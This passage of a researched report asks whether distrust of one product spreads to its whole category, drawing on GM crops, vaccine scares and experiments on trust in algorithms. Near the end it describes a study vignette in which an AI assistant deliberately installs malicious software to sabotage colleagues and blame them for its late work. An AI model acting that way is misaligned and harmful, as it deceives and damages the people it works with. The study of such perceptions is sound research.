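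The public projects have not always stayed separate from the industry. In 2025 ISAAA and Bayer, which by then owned Monsanto's business, held a workshop on biotechnology for Philippine judges and regulators, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). At the next workshop, which an industry association helped to organise, a government scientist presented the iron-zinc rice. A campaigner who saw that programme would have some reason to group the public crop with the companies.

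### One insertion, three countries

Bt brinjal gives a better test of whether the developer matters, because the plants in all three countries below carry the same DNA insertion but different organisations applied to release them. Brinjal is the South Asian name for eggplant. Bt brinjal carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant poisonous to a caterpillar which ruins much of the crop.

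| Country | Applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India | Mahyco, a seed company in which Monsanto held 26% | The environment minister halted the crop in 2010 |
| Bangladesh | A government research institute | Farmers have grown it since 2014 |
| Philippines | A public university | It received a permit in 2022, which the court stopped in 2024 |

India's regulators had approved the crop before the minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted it. He cited opposition from state governments, a lack of scientific consensus and the need for more independent tests. He also wrote that perceptions of Monsanto had heavily influenced public concern about the crop. This is the most direct evidence that anger at the company affected a decision, although Ramesh was judging other people's motives. Mahyco was not a public developer, but its partners included Indian public universities that were preparing cheaper varieties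 for small farmers, and the halt stopped those too.

Bangladesh's institute received the technology through a project funded by the US government's aid agency, and farmers could save the seed. Twenty farmers planted Bt brinjal in 2014, and more than 27,000 did in 2018. In a randomised trial with about 1,200 farm households, researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute and their colleagues found that the crop raised yields by about half and reduced pesticide use.

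A public university's eggplant was also halted in the Philippines, which counts against the impression from the first two rows that public ownership rescued the crop. Bangladesh also had an agriculture minister who strongly supported the crop, so its success there may owe more to her than to public ownership.

### Monsanto's own seeds did well

Monsanto's own crops fared better than public-good crops in the Philippines and India, which suggests that distrust of the company was not the main obstacle. In 2002, the Philippines approved its first GM crop, Monsanto's insect-resistant corn. Manila Bulletin reports that the area under GM corn grew from 10,769 hectares to 741,000 by early 2025. A year earlier, GM varieties covered about 85% of the country's corn land, according to the Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops*. India still allows no GM brinjal, but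 more than 90% of its cotton carries insect-resistance genes, most of which came from Monsanto.

One reason is that most shoppers never see these crops as GM food. Cotton becomes clothing, and much of the corn becomes animal feed. Farmers choose the seed and benefit from it directly. Adopting insect-resistant corn raised farm productivity by an average of 30% in four Philippine provinces, according to ISAAA.

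Timing also helped the company's corn, which received its permit eight years before the Philippine Supreme Court created the environmental writ that MASIPAG and Greenpeace used against Golden Rice. By the time the public crops were ready, the corn was already established, and opponents had more experience and better legal tools.

### Papaya in Hawaii

A public GM crop can succeed when growers urgently need it. In 1992 a virus that stunts papaya trees reached Puna, the district that grew nearly all of Hawaii's papayas. Dennis Gonsalves, a Hawaiian-born plant scientist at Cornell University, and his colleagues were already developing a papaya with a gene from the virus that made the tree resistant. Puna's harvest fell from 53 million pounds in 1992 to 26 million in 1998. Growers received the new seed free that year, and by 2001 the harvest had recovered to 40 million pounds. Most Hawaiian papayas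 are now GM.

This project also needed licences from Monsanto, and it also faced hostility. Vandals cut down thousands of papaya trees, and Japan did not allow imports of the fruit until 2011. But the county that includes Puna exempted papaya when it banned new GM crops in 2013. Local people had watched the orchards die and recover, and papaya growers could tell the council how a ban would hurt them. A federal judge struck down the ban the next year.

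Thailand had the same virus and was testing its own resistant papaya, which government scientists had developed with Cornell. After Greenpeace activists entered a research station in 2004, the government stopped the field trials. The trees had not yet saved any Thai farms, so few growers had a reason to defend them.

### Does the developer's name change what people will eat?

Muringai, Fan and Goddard (2020), in *Canadian consumer acceptance of gene-edited versus genetically modified potatoes*, asked Canadians to choose between potatoes that differed in their benefits, breeding technique and developer. This kind of experiment can isolate the effect of the developer's identity by comparing a government potato with an otherwise identical company potato. The choices were hypothetical, though, and even a perfect version would not capture most of what happened to Golden Rice and Bt brinjal, because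 a court and a minister stopped those crops before most shoppers could choose whether to buy them.

The economist Wallace Huffman varied who described the food instead of who made it. His *Consumer Acceptance of Genetically Modified Food Crops* (2010) reports auctions with randomly chosen adults from large American cities. The information came from the industry (mainly Monsanto and Syngenta), environmental groups such as Greenpeace, and independent third parties. Bidders responded to both the labels and the information, but no type of information dominated, unlike in the pork auctions, where the unfavourable leaflet had more influence. The potato company J.R. Simplot supported the project.

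In earlier auctions, Huffman and his colleagues found that people bid about 14% less for food with a GM label. This modest discount measures dislike of the technique, regardless of who used it. The review *Parameters, practices, and preferences for regulatory review of emerging biotechnology products* reports that trust in agricultural biotechnology companies and in government strongly influences whether people will eat gene-edited food. The surveys behind that finding can't show whether the trust or the willingness to eat the food came first.

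Many opponents of GM food may not care who develops it. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported in 2016 that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed GM food, and that 71% of those opponents wanted it banned whatever its risks and benefits. GM food developed by a charity would probably not win over many of them.

### Why insulin escaped

Medicine made with the same technique met much less resistance. Until the 1980s people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which then produced the hormone. American regulators approved this insulin in 1982, and it has since replaced animal insulin almost everywhere.

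Opinion surveys show the same split. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, about a quarter of people wanted to encourage GM food, while 64% approved of gene therapy, which alters a patient's own cells. The questions were worded differently, so the size of the gap is approximate. In the United States, acceptance of gene editing also seems to depend on whether the purpose is medical or agricultural, according to the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Study Shows the More You Know about GMOs, the More You Accept*. When focus groups there heard "gene editing", they talked about medicine more than farming.

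Insulin had some of the same advantages as nuclear medicine, since the patient gets the benefit and a doctor recommends it. The first GM foods in shops had almost no benefit for the people eating them, because traits such as weedkiller resistance in soybeans help the farmer. Manufacturers also sold the new insulin as "human insulin", an accurate and reassuring name that didn't mention it was made by bacteria. They later withdrew most animal insulin, so the near-universal use of human insulin is not much evidence of what patients thought of it.

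The German company Hoechst applied to make GM insulin near Frankfurt in 1984, but opposition and court cases delayed production until 1998. German patients used imported GM insulin in the meantime.

Some food made with GM technology also avoided hostility. American cheesemakers make most of their hard cheese with an enzyme from GM microbes, and the cheese carries no GM label. So people were hostile to GM products that they recognised as GM and had no personal reason to want, rather than to GM food in general.

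### Europe's rules for the whole category

Europeans once willingly bought food labelled as GM. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled paste made from Zeneca's GM tomatoes, priced below ordinary paste. They sold about 1.8 million cans. Late that year Monsanto's GM soybeans began arriving in Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them. By 1999 both chains had withdrawn the tomato paste, although the product had not changed.

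This looks like category contagion, but two other things were causing alarm at the time. Britain was in the middle of the scandal over infected beef, which had damaged trust in food regulators. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. His claim concerned the technique, not any company's behaviour, so a shopper who believed it had a reason to avoid the tomatoes too.

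Governments then acted against GM crops as a whole. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union authorised no new ones. This pause is called a *de facto* moratorium because no law imposed it. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

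The moratorium stopped all new applicants, but it did not remove Monsanto's insect-resistant maize, which had been approved in 1998, a few months before the pause. That maize is now the only GM crop that European farmers grow. As in the Philippines, Monsanto had arrived early enough to avoid the restrictions that its reputation may have encouraged. Expensive approval rules also favour companies that can afford them. An industry-funded study by the consultancy Phillips McDougall in 2011 estimated that bringing one new GM trait to market cost $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation.

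Philippine courts have also blocked approvals of all GM crops, then reversed or narrowed those bans. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped all new GM applications over a dispute about Bt eggplant trials, and it reversed itself seven months later because those trials had already ended. The 2024 ruling on Golden Rice at first prevented agencies from approving any GM crop, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024). In August 2024 the Court of Appeals limited the ban to Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, the Inquirer reported. Without that ruling, regulators could not have approved the iron-zinc rice in April 2026.

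### A line inside the category

Gene editing makes small, targeted changes to a plant's DNA, often without adding anything from another species. *Gene-Edited Food Adoption Intentions and Institutional Trust in the US* (Lindberg, 2023) reports that supporters describe the results as natural to separate them from GM food, an example of decoupling. Europeans already drew a similar distinction in the 2010 Eurobarometer, in which 55% supported apples modified with genes from other apples, compared with 33% for apples with genes from another species.

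European law did not follow until this year. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the old GM rules. The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026. They entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories created by the new law. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Their developers avoid the GM approval process but must label the seed bags, and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers more extensive changes and keeps the GM requirements for risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, the traits that made Monsanto's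 seeds famous, always go into category 2, however small the edit.

The law classifies plants by their genetic changes and traits, not by who developed them. Gene-edited wheat from Bayer could therefore qualify for category 1. Golden Rice carries genes from maize and a bacterium, so it would stay under the strict GM rules even though public institutes developed it for malnourished children.

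## Does a scandal over one vaccine lower the uptake of others?

Vaccination gives better evidence about spillover than nuclear power or GM crops do, because health services record who received which vaccine, where and when. Researchers can compare children who were due a vaccine before a scandal with those due it afterwards, then look for a second group that the scandal hardly affected as a further comparison. The records also show what people did (step 4 of the chain from anger to use), not just what they told pollsters.

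### Confidence and vaccination in the Philippines

In 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the French company Sanofi's new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne virus that can kill. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had not been infected before vaccination. By the time the government suspended the programme, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. Most of them were probably not at extra risk, since an estimated 80% to 85% of children in the programme had already had dengue. But the public and the media widely blamed the vaccine when vaccinated children fell ill or died.

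*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys from 2015 and 2018 to see whether alarm over the dengue vaccine had spread to vaccines in general. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%. The 2018 survey covered 1,500 people, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which led the study.

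The study had no comparison country, so it can't show how much confidence would have changed without Dengvaxia. Indonesia would have been a poor comparison because confidence there also fell sharply between 2015 and 2018, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, and the country had its own dispute about whether Muslims could accept a measles vaccine.

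Strong agreement is also a strict measure, because someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as a loss. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2022) uses surveys that counted any agreement. The share who agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 97.6% in late 2015 to 65.9% in early 2018, then rose to 88.4% by the end of 2019.

Vaccination fell much less than confidence in vaccine safety. The share of children who received all three doses of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine (DPT) fell 7 points, from 72% in 2017 to 65% in 2018. By comparison, the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell 61 points, and the share who agreed at all fell 32 points. In a country with about 1.7 million births a year, a 7-point drop still means that more than 100,000 fewer babies a year receive all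 three doses.

Distrust may not explain even those 7 points. Ulep and Uy blame most of the recent decline on shortages. In 2015 almost everyone thought vaccines were safe, yet DPT coverage was at its lowest in decades. The government had repeatedly failed to buy enough of the five-in-one vaccine that contains DPT, according to PIDS's *Supply-side issues cause decline in PH's immunization coverage*. The Philippines also had a larger measles outbreak in 2014, two years before the Dengvaxia programme began, than it did in 2019.

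A study for the Philippine science department found instead that distrust caused by Dengvaxia had significantly harmed the country's vaccination efforts, according to The Manila Times' *Dengvaxia controversy led to decline in jabs* (2021). One detail in Ulep and Uy's own data supports this finding. Richer families lost more confidence in vaccines than poorer ones, and their children's vaccination rates also fell further, whereas a shortage of free vaccines would more likely have hurt poorer families most. But vaccination did not recover along with confidence. In 2019 the vaccination rates for polio and measles were at their lowest in five years, at 66% and 67%, according to Inquirer's *DOH eyes higher immunization rate*. Most likely, distrust caused part of the fall in 2018 and supply problems caused most of the longer decline.

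### A spy agency's fake campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children there. The doses were apparently safe. *The Guardian* exposed the scheme on 11 July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then stepped up a campaign against vaccines, accusing health workers of spying and claiming that polio drops would sterilise Muslims.

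Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured vaccination against polio, measles and the diseases covered by DPT. They used a household survey of about 19,000 young children and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's card. They compared children born after the news broke with children old enough to have probably had their first doses already, and tested whether the difference was larger in districts where Islamist parties won more votes in 2008. They expected parents there to have heard more Taliban propaganda and believed more of it.

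Vaccination fell more in districts with more Islamist support. For each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of extra support, the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 points each for DPT and measles. Only 42% of children had a polio dose on their card to begin with. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, relative to those near the bottom. Before the news, vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had not been diverging.

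Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked whether vaccinators had stopped visiting hostile districts. Government records showed no drop in the number of polio drives there, and the Taliban's killings of health workers began only in July 2012, as the study period ended. Parents in these districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. Polio and DPT vaccination rates fell by about 3 percentage points more among girls than among boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines were meant to sterilise girls in particular.

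Because this method only compares districts, it would have missed a fall in vaccination that was equal everywhere. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children were about as likely to be vaccinated at a given age after the news as before. The declines were also larger where more people got their news from religious leaders or relatives instead of newspapers and television, although the mainstream press had covered the CIA scheme thoroughly. This suggests that the news did little damage on its own and much more where an organised group, the Taliban, used it to attack all vaccines. In the social amplification framework, the Taliban were a very effective "station". The evidence on news sources is weaker because it comes from a 2013 survey, and by then the scandal could have changed where people got their news.

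The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators began carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines and involving local clerics around that time. The damage to health lasted longer. Districts with one standard deviation more Islamist support had about 0.8 more polio cases in the years after the scandal, close to the average district's yearly total of 0.9. The difference was still visible in 2014, though less certain.

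### Danish girls and boys

Denmark provides a test of whether a scare about one vaccine reduces the uptake of another. In 2009 it began offering 12-year-old girls a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Boys and girls were due their second dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at the same age. In 2013 a newspaper reported unproven claims that the HPV vaccine caused severe side effects, and a television documentary repeated them in 2015. HPV vaccination fell from about 95% to just over 30%.

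*The contagious nature of a vaccine scare* (Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) studied all 827,716 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 2003 who lived there until they were 13. The table gives the share who had received the second MMR dose by that age. Boys are the comparison group because they were not offered the HPV vaccine.

| | Born 1991–1995 (mostly before the HPV vaccine) | Born 1996–2000 (HPV vaccine popular) | Born 2001–2003 (after the scare) |
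|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 86.4% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| Boys | 85.1% | 82.9% | 78.5% |
| Girls minus boys | 1.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.3 points |

Girls' measles vaccine uptake fell by 7.7 points after the scare, from 87.5% to 79.8%. Uptake also fell by 4.4 points among boys, who were not scheduled for HPV vaccination. Subtracting the boys' fall from the girls' gives an estimated effect of 3.3 points. This calculation is called *difference-in-differences*, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a more elaborate version of it in Pakistan. Among the 90,000 girls born from 2001 to 2003, 3.3 points is about 3,000 who missed a measles vaccination because of a scare about a different vaccine.

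The calculation assumes that girls' uptake would have fallen by as much as boys' without the scare. But parents of boys saw the same news coverage, and if the scare made some of them skip the MMR dose too, the true effect is larger than 3.3 points. Boys' uptake may also have fallen because some parents and doctors forgot that older siblings still needed their second dose after Denmark moved it to age four for children born from April 2004. Gørtz and colleagues doubt that this could explain a drop of that size.

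Before the HPV vaccine existed, girls were 1.3 points ahead of boys (first column of the table). Its arrival raised their lead to 4.6 points, and the scare cut it back to 1.3. So most of the uptake girls lost was a gain that had come with the HPV vaccine. The reason is probably practical, since 91% of the girls who received both vaccines got them in the same week. Parents who came for one vaccine got the other as well, and those who put off the HPV visit might not have made a separate one for measles. The scare could therefore have spilled over to MMR uptake without making parents distrust the MMR vaccine.

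There may have been some distrust as well. Among children born in 2003, the last group in the study, the girls' lead had disappeared, and they were slightly worse off relative to boys than before the HPV vaccine. About 20% of girls born that year had received neither vaccine by 13, compared with 7% of those born from 1997 to 2001.

HPV vaccination itself took several years to recover. Among girls born in 1999 and 2000, 75% started the vaccine in the year they turned 12, but only 25% of those born in 2004 did, according to Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020). Uptake rose again during an information campaign that cost about $1 million and used stories from women with cervical cancer, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Correcting vaccine misinformation is a difficult process, Carolina study shows* (2020). Because the campaign covered the whole country, nobody can say how much of the recovery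 would have happened without it.

### Educated parents and the British MMR scare

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journalist Brian Deer later showed that the paper was fraudulent. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04 and didn't return to 90% until 2011–12.

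Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011), in *Anatomy of a health scare*, found that uptake of the MMR vaccine fell significantly faster among more educated parents. These parents had been more likely than others to give their children the vaccine before the scare, but became less likely afterwards. They also cut back on other childhood vaccines that nobody had criticised, which the economists found somewhat puzzling. One explanation is that parents who stopped believing official advice on MMR also doubted official advice on other vaccines.

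Anderberg and colleagues have a weaker comparison group than the Danish study, which used boys. Newspapers all over Britain covered the scare, so they could only compare parents who may have reacted to it more or less strongly. Educated parents could have been changing their views on vaccines for other reasons. Anderberg and colleagues argue that an unrelated trend would not explain why the decline stopped once the research had been discredited.

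The scare also led some parents to switch from MMR to rival vaccines. Richer parents were more likely than poorer ones to avoid MMR, probably because private clinics sold separate measles, mumps and rubella injections. Income had no such strong effect on the uptake of any other vaccine.

Danish mothers with the most education also reacted most strongly to the HPV scare. But a Danish study of the MMR scare, *Misinformation left a lasting social divide in childhood vaccination* (Sjøgren, 2026), found the opposite. After doubts about the vaccine arose, uptake grew more slowly among children of less educated parents, and the gap has lasted for decades. Education may help people hear about a scare sooner without determining whether they believe it.

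### Where other vaccines held up

In England, the fall in uptake was mostly confined to MMR. Uptake of the diphtheria, tetanus and polio vaccines by the second birthday fell from about 96% to 94%, while MMR uptake fell 12 percentage points. The spillover that Anderberg and colleagues found among educated parents therefore had only a small effect on uptake in the country as a whole.

Japan had a scare over the HPV vaccine in 2013, the same year as Denmark, and its government stopped recommending the vaccine. Uptake fell from about 70% to less than 1%, a larger fall than in Denmark. Yet the share of one-year-olds who received their first measles and rubella dose stayed above 95%. Japanese girls became eligible for the HPV vaccine at about 12, more than a decade after that dose, so parents could not miss both by cancelling one appointment. This supports the practical explanation of the Danish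 result.

A scare in one country may also have little effect in another. Danish newspapers covered the British claims about MMR, but average uptake in Denmark hardly changed. Gørtz and colleagues suggest that the coverage was too brief or that Danish parents saw the scare as a British problem. The second explanation would be an example of decoupling, although the education gap that Sjøgren describes shows that the scare affected some families.

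### After the Covid-19 vaccines

The argument over Covid-19 vaccines lasted for years, and no single scandal divided it into a before and an after, so causes are harder to establish. Much of the recent evidence is also self-reported.

*Changing parental perceptions to childhood immunisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports three surveys of British parents between 2020 and 2022. Parents became less worried about the MMR, HPV and flu vaccines, although more of them refused vaccines. Attitudes to childhood vaccines worsened markedly only among parents who had received fewer than three Covid-19 doses. It looks as if distrust of the Covid-19 vaccine spread to other vaccines in this minority, but these parents may have been turning against vaccines in general for some other reason. British uptake of MMR has been falling for about a decade, and the study found no sign that parents'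 confidence explained the recent decline.

*Parental hesitancy and refusal toward routine childhood vaccination* (2026) surveyed parents whose children had received all their routine vaccines before the pandemic. Of these parents, 9.7% said they would refuse those vaccines if they were deciding today, and another 23.4% said they would hesitate. The change in attitudes may be smaller than these figures suggest, because nobody had asked the parents before the pandemic and some may have had doubts even as they agreed. The question was also hypothetical, so parents could say no without having to act on it.

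Another 2026 study, *Shifting Attitudes from Willingness to Uptake in COVID-19 and Influenza Vaccination*, compared what people said before a vaccination campaign with what they had done by the end of it. Among people hesitant about the Covid-19 vaccine, 56.5% did not get it, while only 30.6% of those hesitant about the flu vaccine went without it. Firm refusal predicted behavior much better, since people who said they would refuse either vaccine had about six times the odds of going without it. A survey that counts hesitant people as refusers will therefore overstate how many people avoid a product, especially a familiar one.

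Covid-19 vaccination could also raise the uptake of other vaccines. In *Understanding barriers and enablers for vaccination against COVID-19 and influenza* (2025), some British health workers said the campaign had reminded them why vaccines matter, and they took the flu vaccine because of it. Others said they were tired of injections and less inclined to get a hepatitis B booster. By their account, offering the flu and Covid-19 vaccines together raised the uptake of both, much as the HPV appointment had raised MMR uptake in Denmark.

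In the United States, the share of kindergartners with both MMR doses fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, while vaccine exemptions reached a record. School closures, missed check-ups and party politics also contributed, so spillover from distrust of Covid-19 vaccines explains at most part of the fall.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The vaccine results probably overstate how far distrust of a frontier lab would reduce the use of tools that share only the "AI" label with its products, such as the breast-screening software. In most countries the same public authority recommends all vaccines, the same clinics give them, and a single schedule sets the dates. A parent who stops trusting the authority has a reason to doubt every vaccine on the schedule, and a parent who skips a visit may miss two vaccines at once. AI tools come from many companies, no single authority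 recommends them all, and a patient who avoids a chatbot doesn't miss a cancer screening as a result. The nearest equivalent to the Danish case would be a hospital that cancels a contract for several AI tools because it distrusts one of them.

Other differences make distrust more likely to spread in AI than among vaccines. Parents had decades of experience with the measles and polio vaccines, which doctors and nurses offered routinely. Most AI tools are new, so users have less experience of their own to weigh against a bad story about another product. In Denmark and Britain, people feared a defect in one particular vaccine, and they could easily see that the others might not have it. Much of the anger at AI companies is about how they behave, which is closer to the CIA's deception in Pakistan.

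A small drop in uptake also does more harm with vaccines than with software that reads breast scans. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks, so a fall of 3 percentage points can put even vaccinated communities at risk. If 3% of patients refused to let software read their breast scans, the other 97% would get the same benefit as before.

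## Do people who see one AI system fail trust other AI systems less?

Health records show who skipped a vaccine, but researchers can't choose who hears about a scandal. In an online experiment, they can write a news story about a failure, change one detail, such as whether a machine or a person made the mistake, and randomly assign each participant a version. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from that detail or from chance. The drawback is that most participants rate imagined situations for a small fee, and nobody turns down a real scan or benefit.

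### Algorithms and clerks

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) named the effect in *Algorithmic Transference*. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, all on failures in government services, and registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

In Study 1b, 300 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, read an article about Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Half read that a poorly trained algorithm had miscalculated payments and pushed people into hunger and debt. The other half read the same article with a person in the algorithm's place. Everyone then rated how likely Arkansas was to get Social Security payments wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who had read about the algorithm gave an Arkansas algorithm an average rating of 4.81, while those who had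 read about the person gave an Arkansas employee 4.30. With a gap of that size, a random reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a random reader of the person story about 60% of the time.

Three more studies with the same design produced similar gaps.

| Failure in the story | What people judged next | People | Rating after an algorithm failed | Rating after a person failed |
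|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas cut a disabled woman's care | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Britain miscalculated Universal Credit | Social Security in Arkansas | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Michigan wrongly accused people of fraud | Fraud checks in the reader's own state | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Michigan miscalculated unemployment benefits | Unemployment benefits in Arkansas | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

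The Arkansas story is based on a real case, in which the state's algorithm cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The effect appeared in the Michigan fraud study even though the participants had trained or worked in computing or high technology. In the largest of the four studies, Longoni and colleagues also gave participants a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms, and people with high scores generalised as much as people with low ones.

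Some of this generalising is sensible, because two states might buy the same software, while a clerk in Michigan and a clerk in Arkansas share little except a job title. Longoni and colleagues think real government systems are unlikely to be much alike, because agencies hire different contractors or write their own software, but participants in the studies had no way of knowing that. The four studies therefore show that people generalise more from algorithms than from clerks, but not whether they generalise too much.

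### Why one algorithm seems to stand for the rest

Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on an old finding in social psychology, that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. They first checked that people treat algorithms as outsiders. They had 300 participants rate how much algorithms, and people doing the same jobs, belonged to the participants' own group. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated algorithms 1.86 on average and people 5.34.

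The largest of the four studies, Study 2, tested whether this perceived sameness explains the gap. Everyone first read that states get 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations wrong, so both groups started with the same expectation of error. After judging Arkansas, they rated how alike the algorithms (or the people) doing this work in different states probably were. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46. Longoni and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the 0.67-point gap between the groups came from perceived sameness. The estimate was 0.48, and the remaining 0.19 was small enough to be chance. They also tested whether people blamed the algorithm's failure on something inside it and the clerk's on circumstances, but this explained none of the gap.

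The mediation analysis has a weakness. Participants rated how similar algorithms are after judging the Arkansas case, so those who had just predicted a second failure may have rated algorithms as similar to be consistent.

Study 3 avoids that problem by directly changing how similar the algorithms seem to people. Some of its 403 participants read that states use different contractors, that the resulting algorithms have very little in common, and that it would be hard to put them in one group. Without this passage, people rated the Arkansas algorithm 5.28 and the Arkansas employee 4.39. With it, they rated the algorithm 4.64 and the employee 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that perceived sameness causes the effect. But the passage nearly told people what to conclude, and company advertising would not be as blunt or as readily believed.

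Human oversight also removed the gap, in Study 5. After reading that a Michigan algorithm had got most of its disability calculations wrong, people rated the chance of errors by an Ohio algorithm at 5.39 if it decided alone and 4.30 if it made a first calculation and a person made the final decision. People who read about a Michigan employee's failure rated the chance of errors by an Ohio employee at 4.60. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people no longer see a machine as an outsider when it works with a person. A simpler explanation is that a person who checks the figures can catch mistakes, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

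In Study 4, with 400 people, the effect also appeared only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41, so this was not a small group. People with lower scores did not judge the algorithm more harshly than the person.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different reason in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments across different contexts, they too found that people generalise an AI system's errors more broadly than comparable human errors. They suggest this happens because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. This fits with Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), who found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms' advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn.

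Both explanations can be true, because they cover different parts of the inference. A perceived inability to learn explains why people expect a faulty system to keep failing. To expect another company's system to fail too, they must also think the two systems are alike.

### How much did opinion fall?

Everyone in the Longoni studies read about a failure, either by an algorithm or by a person, so the studies can't show how much the news lowered anyone's opinion. Suppose Americans would have rated the Arkansas algorithm 4.7 and the Arkansas employee 4.2 before reading anything. The British story would then have moved each rating by only about 0.1, and nearly all of the half-point gap would come from distrust of algorithms that people already had.

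Longoni and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Telling people that algorithms differ closed the gap, which should not have happened if the gap came only from a general dislike of algorithms. So the gap probably reflects people generalising from one algorithm to others, but its size doesn't show how far trust fell.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) supplies the missing comparison. Participants read about an office assistant with an important deadline, described to some as an AI and to others as a human. In the bad version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can blame the damage for its late work, and its colleagues are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure, and nothing much happens. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the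 assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders.

The first study asked 720 Americans about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. The second named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 Americans about all AIs and all humans.

| Group rated for immorality | After neutral behaviour | After bad behaviour | Change |
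|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One story about wrongdoing by an AI assistant, Ezal, raised people's suspicion of AIs in general by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Ezal's own rating as an AI rose by 2.79 points, so about 40% of the change carried over to AIs in general.

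It is less clear whether blame spreads more among AIs than among humans. In the first study, blame also spread to human assistants, and the difference between +1.19 and +0.82 was not statistically significant, which conflicts with the Longoni results. In the second study, blame spread to AIs in general but hardly at all to humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a homogeneous group, as Longoni and colleagues found. They also suggest that people have too little experience with AI to have settled views about it, but have met enough humans to know that one bad assistant proves little about the rest. If the second idea is right, spillover should shrink as people get to know more AI systems.

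Unlike the first study, the second named the assistant, used a wider category and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. Blame still spread to AIs but no longer spread to humans, and it is impossible to tell which of the three changes stopped it from spreading to humans.

"Double standard" refers to how much opinions changed, and people did not think worse of AIs than of humans overall. Even participants who had read about Ezal, an AI that sabotaged its colleagues, rated AIs less immoral (3.61) than participants who had read a harmless story rated humans (4.05). The average rating of how likely AIs were to do the right thing also fell only slightly, from 4.95 to 4.73.

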